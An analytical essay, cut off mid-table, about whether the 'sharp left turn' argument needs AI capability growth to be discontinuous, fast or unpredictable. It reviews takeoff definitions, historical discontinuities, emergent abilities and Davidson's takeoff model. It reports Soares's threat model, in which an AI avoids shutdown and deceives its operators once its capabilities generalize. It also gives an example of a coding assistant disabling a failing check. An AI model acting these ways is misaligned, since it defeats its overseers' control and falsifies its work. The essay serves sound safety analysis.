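# Continuity, speed and predictability of AI capability growth, and which of them the sharp left turn argument needs

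## The sharp left turn and the three questions inside it

The sharp left turn is a hypothesis that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named in 2022. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but that whatever had made it do as its developers wished will not work there.

Disputes about the sharp left turn tend to become disputes about the pace of AI progress. Someone says that progress has been gradual, so there will be time to notice trouble. Someone else replies that gradual progress can be very fast, or that few people predicted the recent advances. These claims are about different questions, but this is easy to miss because people usually discuss them in the same terms.

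### Alignment, capability and generalization

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Capability is what the system can do, and a capability level is how well it performs on a stated measure, such as the share of problems it solves on a mathematics test. A system can have one without the other. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a program that fails a check, and the assistant skilfully disables the check, it is capable but poorly aligned. An assistant that attempts the intended repair and botches it is well aligned but not capable enough for the task.

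Generalization means performing or behaving as learned in situations unlike those seen in training. A child who learns to add with apples and can then add coins has generalized. The range of situations covered by an AI's training is called its training distribution, and generalizing far means working well a long way outside that range. Both skills and trained dispositions, such as letting an operator switch the system off, can carry over to new settings. Soares worries about systems whose skills carry over but whose dispositions do not.

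### Soares's claim

Soares starts by guessing that some team will build an AI that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, to the point where it threatens the world more or less on its own. It probably won't need training aimed at its most impressive feats. Soares points out that humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. He thinks the system's alignment will prove to have been shallow at the same moment its capabilities generalize.

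Soares uses the image of an "attractor well" to explain why the two should diverge. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. Soares thinks good general reasoning is like the bottom of the bowl, because an AI can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different training tasks, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. On this view, an AI trained hard enough on almost any demanding set of tasks should move towards the same way of reasoning.

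Soares says the well has a free parameter, which is what the AI is optimizing for. Accurate thinking is as useful for one goal as for another. He sees nothing that pulls an AI's objectives towards its developers' preferences with comparable force, and so no second well for alignment.

This would explain why alignment does not improve by itself as capability grows. Soares also makes a stronger claim, that sliding into the capabilities well will break safeguards that used to work. A system that reasons well will find that it can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, which conflicts with a trained habit of accepting shutdown. Soares compares such habits to mistakes in arithmetic that a person stops making after learning arithmetic properly.

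He illustrates the sequence with an invented company, OpenMind. Its engineers train AI systems in many video games and simulated environments, and the systems readily learn to pursue an objective described in English. To teach the systems to accept shutdown, the engineers train them to let certain characters remove them from a game. To teach them to have a low impact on the world, they discourage strip-mining in Minecraft. The systems also answer moral questions as well as any other kind, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. After one system takes the turn, the training that stopped it from persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, because it taught accurate thinking. But the shutdown training stops working, and the system starts avoiding shutdown and deceiving its operators where deception helps.

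The real case behind the invented company is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever increased inclusive genetic fitness, the biologists' term for how well an organism spreads its genes. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment this served fitness well enough. They could not reason abstractly enough to derive the same behaviour from the idea of fitness. Humans now can, but they have not made fitness their goal. They invented contraception, and they still enjoy good food for its own sake.

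By the sharp left turn, Soares means an AI acquiring intelligence general enough to be dangerous, of the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Many readers take him to mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, the improved version does the same, and the result is runaway growth in ability. He says in a footnote that this is one way the turn could happen but not what he means. He points out that humans outstripped the other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to rebuild them.

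By his own account, he has not argued for all of this. He simply states the central claim as a summary of his position, and he concedes that human engineers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee these difficulties and adjust their training. The evolutionary case is also a single case. He is candid about what evidence would change his mind, but he leaves an outsider with little to check. He expects systems to score better and better on alignment tests before the turn, giving false comfort, so he does not count good scores against his view. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, although he cannot say in advance which thresholds. He adds that, inconveniently, most of the early warning he expects has already appeared, so people who doubt him now will probably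 go on doubting until it is too late.

Soares discusses the pace of progress in response to an objection. The objection is that before a small team could build an AI able to overpower everyone, some larger body, such as a state, would have a slightly worse AI and could use it to keep the new one in check. Soares again answers with evolution, arguing that natural selection worked continuously, yet the arrival of humans sharply "kinked" the curves of what animals could do, in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

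A kink is a sudden change in the rate of growth. Elsewhere in the same post he says capabilities "leap forward", which suggests a jump from one level to a much higher one. He also says they "quickly improve", which is about calendar time, and describes the system sliding into a well, which suggests an unbroken path that might take any amount of time. He gives no figure for how long the turn lasts. Whether evidence of smooth progress counts against his argument depends on which of these pictures the argument needs.

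### Takeoff and its adjectives

The older debate about takeoff has the same ambiguity. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level or economically important to far beyond human ability. It differs from timelines, which are how long it will be until advanced AI arrives. Timelines can be long and takeoff short, or the reverse.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, did much to set the terms of this debate. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) contrasted fast takeoff, a breakthrough within a small group, with slow takeoff, a continuous acceleration spread more widely. Takeoff counts as slow under his test if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling is fast compared with growth of 3 per cent a year, at which the economy takes about 23 years to double.

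Used in this way, "slow" describes the shape of the curve. Two histories could reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, on the same day, one gradually and the other suddenly. In the gradual history, AI has been useful and increasingly powerful for years beforehand, while in the sudden one it does little until the last moment. Oddly, this means that AI is more capable in the "slow" history on every day before the end. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows this with superimposed graphs in which the "slow" line lies above the "fast" one throughout.

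*Davidson on takeoff speeds* reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which takeoff is gradual but lasts only a few years. Davidson predicted about three years between AIs that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AIs that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AIs within a further year. The post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is so steep that nobody would want to ski down it.

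Christiano wrote in his essay that slow takeoff seems to mean a larger impact from AI, sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected to this phrasing when he went through the essay line by line in a discussion published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He found it disingenuous because people who hold slow-takeoff views usually expect the large impact to be further from the present. Both statements can be true because Christiano was timing AI's impact relative to the arrival of superintelligence, while Yudkowsky was timing it relative to 2021.

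Three years after that exchange, the terms were still unsettled. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Raemon (2024) reported having long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time. Raemon weakly expected smooth takeoffs to take less calendar time on average, because AI already helps to build more AI along the way, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon also objected that policymakers who hear "slow" will reasonably suppose that there is time.

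Some readers thought *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term* replaced one confusion with another. One observed that a gradual curve is still less steep even if it starts earlier, just as a flight that leaves on Friday is no slower than a drive that starts on Monday. Another doubted that "smooth" would help, because it too sounds like progress steady enough for ordinary people to follow and control. The second objection is hard to answer, since steady progress can take a short or a long time.

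The meaning of "continuous" drifted in another direction, towards "foreseeable". Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) compares the competing usages and traces his own to Katja Grace, who defined a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. His earlier post *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* inverts her definition, calling a takeoff continuous if it roughly follows an extrapolation from the past. Under this definition, whether a curve is continuous depends on somebody's forecast as well as on the curve. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* lists "slow", "soft" and "gradual" as synonyms and warns that nobody means "continuous" in the mathematical sense, since a continuous function can describe even the most abrupt takeoff.

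An AI safety textbook from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA tries to clear up the confusion but partly repeats it. Its section *Takeoff* treats speed and continuity as separate factors and notes that people often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably. It then describes continuity as a measure of "surprise", so a jump that everybody expected would count as continuous. Suppose a bridge opens on the day the engineers promised and replaces an hour's ferry crossing with a five-minute drive. Nobody is surprised, but the crossing time never takes the values in between. The textbook also says that continuity lets developers test safety measures on weaker systems first and lets governments prepare rules in advance. Such testing requires systems of intermediate ability to exist, whereas preparing rules in advance requires a forecast.

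Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that many at the company think the safest combination is short timelines and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is an outside reconstruction of that position (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability). It adds "continuous" on the guess that Altman means that as well. The addition matters to the case for safety because a slow takeoff gives society time to respond, while a continuous one avoids sudden leaps past existing safety measures and lets each generation of AI help align the next, even if the generations follow one another quickly.

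### Pulling the properties apart

After his complaint, Raemon opened a poll for better terms. The candidates included smooth/sharp, long/short, continuous/discontinuous, steep/shallow and predictable/unpredictable, all meant to name a single distinction. One commenter under *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term* rejected that premise and listed several properties that people care about. One is duration, especially the time between the first transformatively useful AIs and generally superhuman ones. Another is smoothness, meaning whether progress comes from many small innovations and steady scaling or from a few large innovations. Predictability is listed separately because a smooth trend can still be hard to forecast if the rate of innovation varies a lot. The list also includes tunability, which is whether developers can produce models at every intermediate level of ability.

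The commenter added that these properties are "quite correlated", and listing them separately does not show that they occur separately. A reply in the thread sketched how they might. If superintelligence takes 10³⁴ arithmetic operations of training and the first transformative systems take about a third as many, developers who simply train larger and larger models would pass through both points smoothly, perhaps a year apart. Another commenter noted that steady improvement on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, does not show which level of performance will be economically or technologically transformative.

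Three of these questions matter most for the sharp left turn, and they can be told apart on a graph of capability against calendar time. Continuity is whether the line jumps from one level to a much higher one without passing through the levels between. Speed is how steeply the line rises, measured by the months or years between two given levels. Predictability is whether anyone could have drawn the line in advance, which is a separate question because even a slow, continuous rise may be unforeseen.

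## Continuity: what counts as a jump

On a graph of capability against calendar time, a sudden jump in capability, a sudden change in its growth rate, and a steep but smooth curve can look alike at a coarse scale.

Suppose the best AI system scores 10 on a 100-point test. If the next system scores 60, and no developer has built or could build one that scores 30, the best score has jumped. If the best score rose by 2 points a year until last spring and has risen by 20 a year since, its curve has a kink. If it climbed from 10 to 60 in six weeks, passing through 20, 30, 40 and 50, the curve is steep. If f(t) is the best score at time t, a jump is a break in f and a kink is a break in its slope, f′. A steep curve has a large f′ but need not have a break in f or f′.

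In *Continuity Assumptions*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit contrasts a jump with a steep curve. The jump is the Heaviside step function, which stays at one height up to a certain point and at a greater height after it. The steep curve looks the same from far away, but up close it has a slope. Kulveit considers the two fundamentally different because a slope implies intermediate systems, such as an AI that has begun to deceive its operators but is bad at it. With a true step there are no such systems, and a safeguard that works on everything below the step has to work the first time on whatever lies above it.

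Nobody could apply this test literally to AI, because companies release models one at a time, so the best score to date always rises in small jumps. A more useful test is whether systems at the levels in between exist, or whether developers could make them, for instance by training a somewhat smaller model. Past data may not show this, because if somebody tests AI systems only once a year, a climb that took three months will look the same on a graph as a jump.

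### Departures from a trend

Katja Grace's definition, which Matthew Barnett inverted to define continuous takeoff, avoids this difficulty by comparing each advance with past progress. Her research group, AI Impacts, describes how it measures a discontinuity in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers decide whether the earlier record looks more like a straight line or an exponential, then use its average rate of progress to calculate how long it would have taken to reach the new value. From that they subtract the years that actually passed. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

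Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity can depend on whether past progress is modelled as a line or an exponential. Suppose a measure stands at 1.0 and a new device doubles it. If the measure had been growing by 10 per cent a year, the doubling is worth ln 2 / ln 1.1, or about 7.3 years of progress. If it had been growing in a straight line by 0.1 a year, the doubling is worth 10 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial at ten years and large at a hundred, so this one is substantial only if the past trend is treated as linear.

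The growth rate also affects how large a jump must be to count. On a trend that doubles every four months, a sudden doubling equals four months of progress. To reach the ten-year threshold, a new system would have to be thirty doublings ahead of the trend, a factor of about a billion. Hardly anything in a fast-moving field could cross thresholds that suit ships and bridges, so the absence of such large jumps there is weak evidence against jumps in general.

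Because Grace's definition relies on a forecast, it can miss a jump in the graph or count a discontinuity where the graph has no jump. Suppose nothing happens for a century, and then one invention delivers all the progress that people had expected in that century. The level has jumped, but AI Impacts counts no discontinuity, because the new value lies on the old trend. If a measure instead passes through every level but bends upwards, the first points after the bend lie above the old trend and can count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts generally waits for the third such point before it treats the faster growth as a new trend. A takeoff that climbed through every level of ability much faster than anyone had extrapolated would be discontinuous by Barnett's definition and continuous by Kulveit's.

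### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) used the measure to find out how often technologies jump ahead of their past trends. The group gathered about ninety suggestions from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, a prize it offered, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. It then looked for data on whatever each invention might have changed. The results cover 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

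Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. There were 88 discontinuities in all, 39 of them worth a century or more. Many were in records too patchy to extrapolate with much confidence, so the researchers also judged which ones clearly broke with an established trend. Fourteen were clear breaks worth at least a century, and ten events caused them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events and suggests possible causes.

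| Event | What leapt | Years of earlier progress | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of ever taller pyramids |
| SS Great Eastern, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable in place of ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A working successor to the first cable, which failed after about a month |
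| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | A weapon of terror, with range at the expense of accuracy |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Over 100 | Aircraft range reaching the width of the ocean |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for weight | About 7,000 | A new source of energy |
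| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | A minimum speed for crossing an ocean |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of material |

The missile shows how steady progress can produce a jump in a record. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start out fast enough to coast to its target. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, that means about 7,000 knots, on a simplified calculation that ignores friction and the curvature of the Earth. Rockets could gain speed and range gradually for years without affecting the record, because none could cross the Atlantic. The first that could was about 35 times as fast as the best aeroplane. Grace points out that someone watching the rocket trend could plausibly have forecast the jump.

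Of the trends studied, 32 per cent had at least one large and clear discontinuity, and on average these discontinuities supplied 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. These figures cannot give a rate for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to have discontinuities, and they treat their results as a loose upper bound. They also dated each improvement to the latest year it could have happened. If they knew only that one had come between 2010 and 2015, for example, they put it in 2015, which can make gradual progress look sudden. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

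The number of discontinuities also depends on the curve that the researchers assume. On the usual linear or exponential fits, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of Royal Navy warships, which Grace used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a definite date. On a hyperbolic fit, the warships show no discontinuities, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

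Grace's group separated features that are good to have, such as the size of a ship, from measures of what people were mainly trying to achieve. The 16 measures of product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that came close to measuring a product's main purpose had a discontinuity of a century. Six trends is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that large gaps stay open mostly where few people are working to close them.

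Discontinuities also tended to come with kinks, which are fairly sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a kink, and in fourteen of those a kink coincided with a discontinuity. After the superconductor discontinuity, for example, progress sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Part of this link must come from the definition, since a kink puts the next few points above the old trend line. Grace offers the link as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a departure from trend is a sign that more fast progress will follow.

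Only two of the trends concerned AI: the strength of chess programs and the error rate in image recognition. Neither had a ten-year discontinuity. AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of a very short trend. The chess data include a point from 2007 or 2008 that was four or five years ahead of trend, though AI Impacts' pages differ on the details.

### What goes on the axes

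How large a jump looks can depend on the graph's horizontal axis. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for playing Go and other board games, look like a leap when ability is plotted against time. Kulveit says the leap is much less pronounced when ability is plotted against something like the learning effort that went into each system.

Whether a gain counts as a jump can depend on what it is plotted against. Suppose that a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, and that a company which has been using 10²⁴ operations spends 10²⁷ on its next model. The new model scores 30 points higher than the last one. This looks like a jump on a graph against calendar time, but on a graph against computation, with a logarithmic scale, it is three steps along a straight line. The company could have trained models with 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations in between.

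Capability growth that is continuous over time can also look like a jump when plotted against another variable. A commenter under *Continuity Assumptions* imagines an AI that gains the ability to improve itself while its computing power stays constant. Its capability would rise vertically on a graph against computing power, but continuously, if quickly, on a graph against time.

Another commenter raised a harder case, in which a process is smooth at every moment but its final result changes abruptly with the starting point. A marble placed near the top of a ridge rolls smoothly into the valley on one side. If it starts a centimetre across the ridge, it rolls just as smoothly into the other valley. The commenter expects learning to behave like this, and thinks the ability to self-improve probably does too. Soares's attractor well allows the same thing. Any one system could slide into it gradually,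 yet a slightly larger model might slide in where a slightly smaller one did not.

Whether growth counts as a jump also depends on what is measured. Soares's evolutionary example relies on measures such as airspeed. AI Impacts replies to this kind of argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It argues that evolution selected for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, not for the activities at which humans excel, and that it is unclear whether humans improved disproportionately on earlier hominids by that measure. AI Impacts infers that anyone who aimed directly at human-like success could probably have made creatures with chimp-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse. This is a good reply where developers aim at an ability and improve it step by step, but it helps less against Soares, who expects the dangerous abilities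 to appear without anyone training for them.

AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero. There were no Xootr scooters until the first day of production, so the first one represented infinitely many years of progress. An ability that no AI had before would also start from zero. AI Impacts argues that if such an ability were important, some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too, and that such jumps are rare. This argument depends on someone tracking the broader measure.

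### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known dispute about jumps in AI is over how performance changes with training computation or model size. As language models scale up, their cross-entropy loss falls very regularly. This loss is lower the more probability a model gives to the words that actually come next. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which performance did not improve as regularly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

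Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA did not show a similar rise until 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, but PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance without the significant changes they had suggested.

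Like Grace's definition, this one depends on both the shape of a graph and what people could have foreseen. The graphs also had few points. The PaLM model that succeeded on Word in Context used about ten times as much training computation as the next smaller one. With no model between them, the data could not show whether performance jumped or rose steeply but continuously.

Wei and colleagues themselves noticed that the scoring might be partly responsible. Many of the tasks used exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time, and the model gets each token right independently with the same probability. If that probability is 0.7, the model gets 0.7¹⁰, or 3 per cent, of its answers right. At 0.8 the figure is 11 per cent, at 0.9 it is 35 per cent, and at 0.99 it is 90 per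 cent. A steady rise in per-token accuracy can therefore produce a score that stays low and then rises sharply.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this into a general explanation, which became known as the mirage hypothesis. They argued that linear or continuous metrics show "smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). When they replotted results with continuous measures, they found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some genuine discontinuities could exist.

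The exact-match curve in the example is also continuous, but it is steep enough to look like a jump, and its steepness depends on the choice of measure. The steeper measure is sometimes the right one. A telephone number with one wrong digit out of ten doesn't reach the intended person, so someone who needs the whole number should care about exact match. A mirage in this sense can still be a sudden change in what a system is useful or dangerous for.

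Wei and colleagues had already observed that scoring without partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because they saw the same pattern in classification tasks, where the answer is a choice between options. Du and colleagues developed this objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), arguing that some continuous measures look smooth because they can improve without the model learning anything about the task. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's stated probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options and evenly spread answers, a model that always puts full confidence in option A averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent gets 0.75, which is half the first model's score, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues concluded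 that abilities appear when the training loss falls to a tipping point, and that using continuous measures does not remove that tipping point.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports real jumps in a small model, where several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, all changed suddenly at the same time. A scoring rule would be unlikely to make unrelated measures jump together. The result does not show whether large models behave the same way.

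A third position may reconcile much of this. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeats training with the same data and settings but different random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that fix a model's starting point. Some runs learn a skill and others do not, and the results fall into separate clusters even on continuous measures. As models get larger, however, the probability of landing in the successful cluster may rise continuously. Individual runs would then show a jump that disappears when many runs are averaged. Because many full-size training runs were too expensive, the experiments used toy models and large models that had been partly reset. Companies also train a frontier model only once or a few times because of the expense, so they see the results of individual runs rather than the average.

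*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes a study in which Sun and Wang examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. This is good evidence against the idea that most abilities appear at the same critical size in every model. It is weaker evidence about individual models, because the overall trend would also look smooth if thousands of models jumped at different sizes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

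### The record up to 2026

Broad measures of AI capability plotted against calendar time show a recent increase in slope but no large jump. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

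Since then the index has stayed near its new line. According to Epoch, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch's estimate of the trend since September 2024, with data to 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year. By the years-of-progress measure, and taking GPT-5 as the previous record, Astra came between three weeks and two months early. By then the index was more than two years ahead of where the slope from before April 2024 would have put it. That whole gap comes from the kink, and no single model jumped that far.

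Hacking ability looks different. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the trends it had estimated for cyber capability. Both are departures from trend on Grace's definition, but when a trend doubles every few months, even a result four times above it is less than a year ahead. The two results could be the start of a faster trend or a one-off gain after which the old rate resumes. Two models are too few to tell, so AI Impacts' practice of waiting for a third point seems sensible here. The two releases also don't show whether the developers had, or could have trained, models at intermediate levels of ability.

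A steady index is compatible with a surge in hacking. Grace suspects that jumpy narrow trends average out into smoother broad ones. If so, an index of many benchmarks would be especially unlikely to show a leap in one skill. She is unsure, because she also found cases where a narrow trend, such as rocket altitude, rose smoothly until it overtook the broader record and abruptly changed that record's slope.

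### Smooth curves drawn afterwards

Once the data are in, people can probably find some measure of AI progress that follows a smooth curve. Even if an AI redesigned itself from mediocre to superhuman in an afternoon, each version might be only slightly better than the last, and somebody could plot the versions in order. According to a commenter under *Continuity Assumptions*, Soares and Yudkowsky expect that people will be able to draw some continuous curves after the fact, but that these will not be the curves with the most practical impact, and that nobody could have identified them in advance. If any smooth curve counts, the claim that AI progress is continuous can never be false, so it gives no reason for reassurance.

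Kulveit answered that people can also choose measures that show a jump. He expected some curves to jump, mostly in dimensions that no one cares about, so the disagreement has to be about the dimensions that matter. AI Impacts excluded from its survey obscure measures that someone could construct to contain a discontinuity, such as the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries from one grocery store to Grace's street over the period in which her household discovered the store. A rule that excludes measures contrived to show a jump should also exclude those contrived to look smooth.

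The reply succeeds only if people agree on a measure before seeing the result. The Epoch index and the Institute's cyber trends meet that condition for the newest models, because both already had a trend that those models could follow or break. They help less with Soares's claim, because there is no agreed measure of how far an AI's abilities reach beyond its training. Until there is one, neither side can show that this reach has been growing smoothly or that it is about to jump.

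## Speed: how long growth takes in calendar time

Capability can grow smoothly over ten years or over ten days. Speed is the time between two capability levels, so a claim about speed means little without specifying the levels. Suppose a chess program takes twenty years to get from beginner to grandmaster and six months to get from grandmaster to unbeatable. Whether its progress seems slow or fast depends on which of those two periods someone cares about.

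### Three ways to time a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), measures takeoff from when an AI is roughly as capable as a human to when it is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. As AI Impacts summarises his scale, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought that a takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to react and let developers test a series of slightly more powerful systems, while in a takeoff lasting hours, what happened inside a single project would matter most.

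Christiano's test, which looks for a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, uses world output instead. AI Impacts quotes a companion version, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Statisticians already estimate world output, so nobody has to judge when an AI has become "human-level". But output depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what it can do, and the test can give odd results even when AI output grows at a steady rate. Suppose AI accounts for 1 per cent of world output and doubles every four months, while the rest stays constant. After sixteen months the total has grown by only about 15 per cent, and over the next year it roughly doubles. No four-year doubling came first, so this takeoff is fast on Christiano's test, although the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

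Davidson measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the task and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. Davidson estimates that AI at the 20 per cent level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. He admits that this starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5 per cent was too low because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could reach it, and 50 per cent was too high because AI might already have transformed the world by then.

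The same history can be classified differently under each definition. Suppose AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of tasks to 100 per cent in three years and reaches superintelligence eight months later, while regulators keep most of it out of the economy until the end. Davidson would measure a takeoff of three years. Bostrom would call the last eight months a moderate takeoff. By Christiano's test, the takeoff would probably be fast, because economic output would barely have grown before it exploded.

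### Davidson's model

Davidson set out his model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The model treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a speed that changes along the way.

Davidson's model assumes that some amount of computation, however enormous, would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms reduce the amount needed. It defines "effective compute" as the quality of the algorithms times the computation a dollar buys times the dollars spent on the largest training run, so the growth rates of the three add.

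The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20 per cent of them. Davidson's best guess is 10³⁶ operations for the first and 10³² for the second, a gap of 10,000 times. The evidence is rough. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would put the gap at nearly 100,000 times. Extrapolating from the relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests only about 100 times. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

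The speed depends first on human investment. Davidson expects spending to surge once AI can readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks, a moment he calls "wake up". Companies could then raise effective compute about fivefold a year by devoting a growing share of the world's chips to their largest training run. Once that share stops growing, growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year. In a simple version of Davidson's model, crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute takes about eight years.

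The speed also depends on how much AI helps to build better AI. If AI does half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and get through it twice as fast. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, but how much this helps depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow everything down. With Davidson's best guess for that bottleneck, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies research output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20 per cent gives a boost of 1.25 to about 2 times, while automating 75 per cent gives 4 to 64 times, so progress is much faster in the late stages of automation than in the early ones.

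| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple version, human investment only | 8 |
| Fuller treatment of human investment | 12 |
| With AI automating research and the economy | 5 |
| Median when the inputs vary over their plausible ranges | 4 |
| Also allowing that AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

In the final version, Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. He then adjusted the results by judgement for things the model leaves out, including jumps and delays in putting AI to use, and estimated a 25 per cent chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. Even without any jump or kink, he put the chance of a takeoff under one year at about 15 per cent and under five years at about 60 per cent. If AGI were easier to build,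 needing about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, his overall chance of a takeoff shorter than a year would rise to about 40 per cent.

The main criticism is that the model's structure, which Davidson chose partly for convenience, influences the results as much as its inputs do. A critic who read the code found that it derives the difficulty of the easiest tasks from the difficulty of the hardest. If new evidence raises the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ operations but leaves the requirement for automating 20 per cent of tasks unchanged, the code makes automating 5 per cent of tasks more than ten times easier, and investors "wake up" about two and a half years sooner. There is no obvious reason for the real world to behave this way. The critic also argued that a complicated model's output is evidence only if there is reason to think its parts interact as their real counterparts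 do, and that Davidson had defended the parameter values more than the structure.

Davidson lists other limits. The model includes computation and algorithms as inputs to AI development but not data, and it leaves out the lag between building an AI and using it. It also cannot predict when milestones such as superhuman deception will arrive. This last limit matters most for the sharp left turn, because Soares worries about particular dangerous abilities, which may come early or late in the rise from 20 to 100 per cent. The model is more useful for showing that ordinary economic assumptions, none of which is a jump, can produce a takeoff of a few years or less.

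### Continuity sets no speed limit

A simple formula shows how fast a continuous curve can become. Let capability at month t be

c(t) = (1 − t/60)^(−3.1)

on a measure that starts at 1. The curve has no jumps or kinks before month 60, and it passes through every level on the way up. The first doubling takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Level at the end | Month it ends |
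|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 2 | 12.0 |
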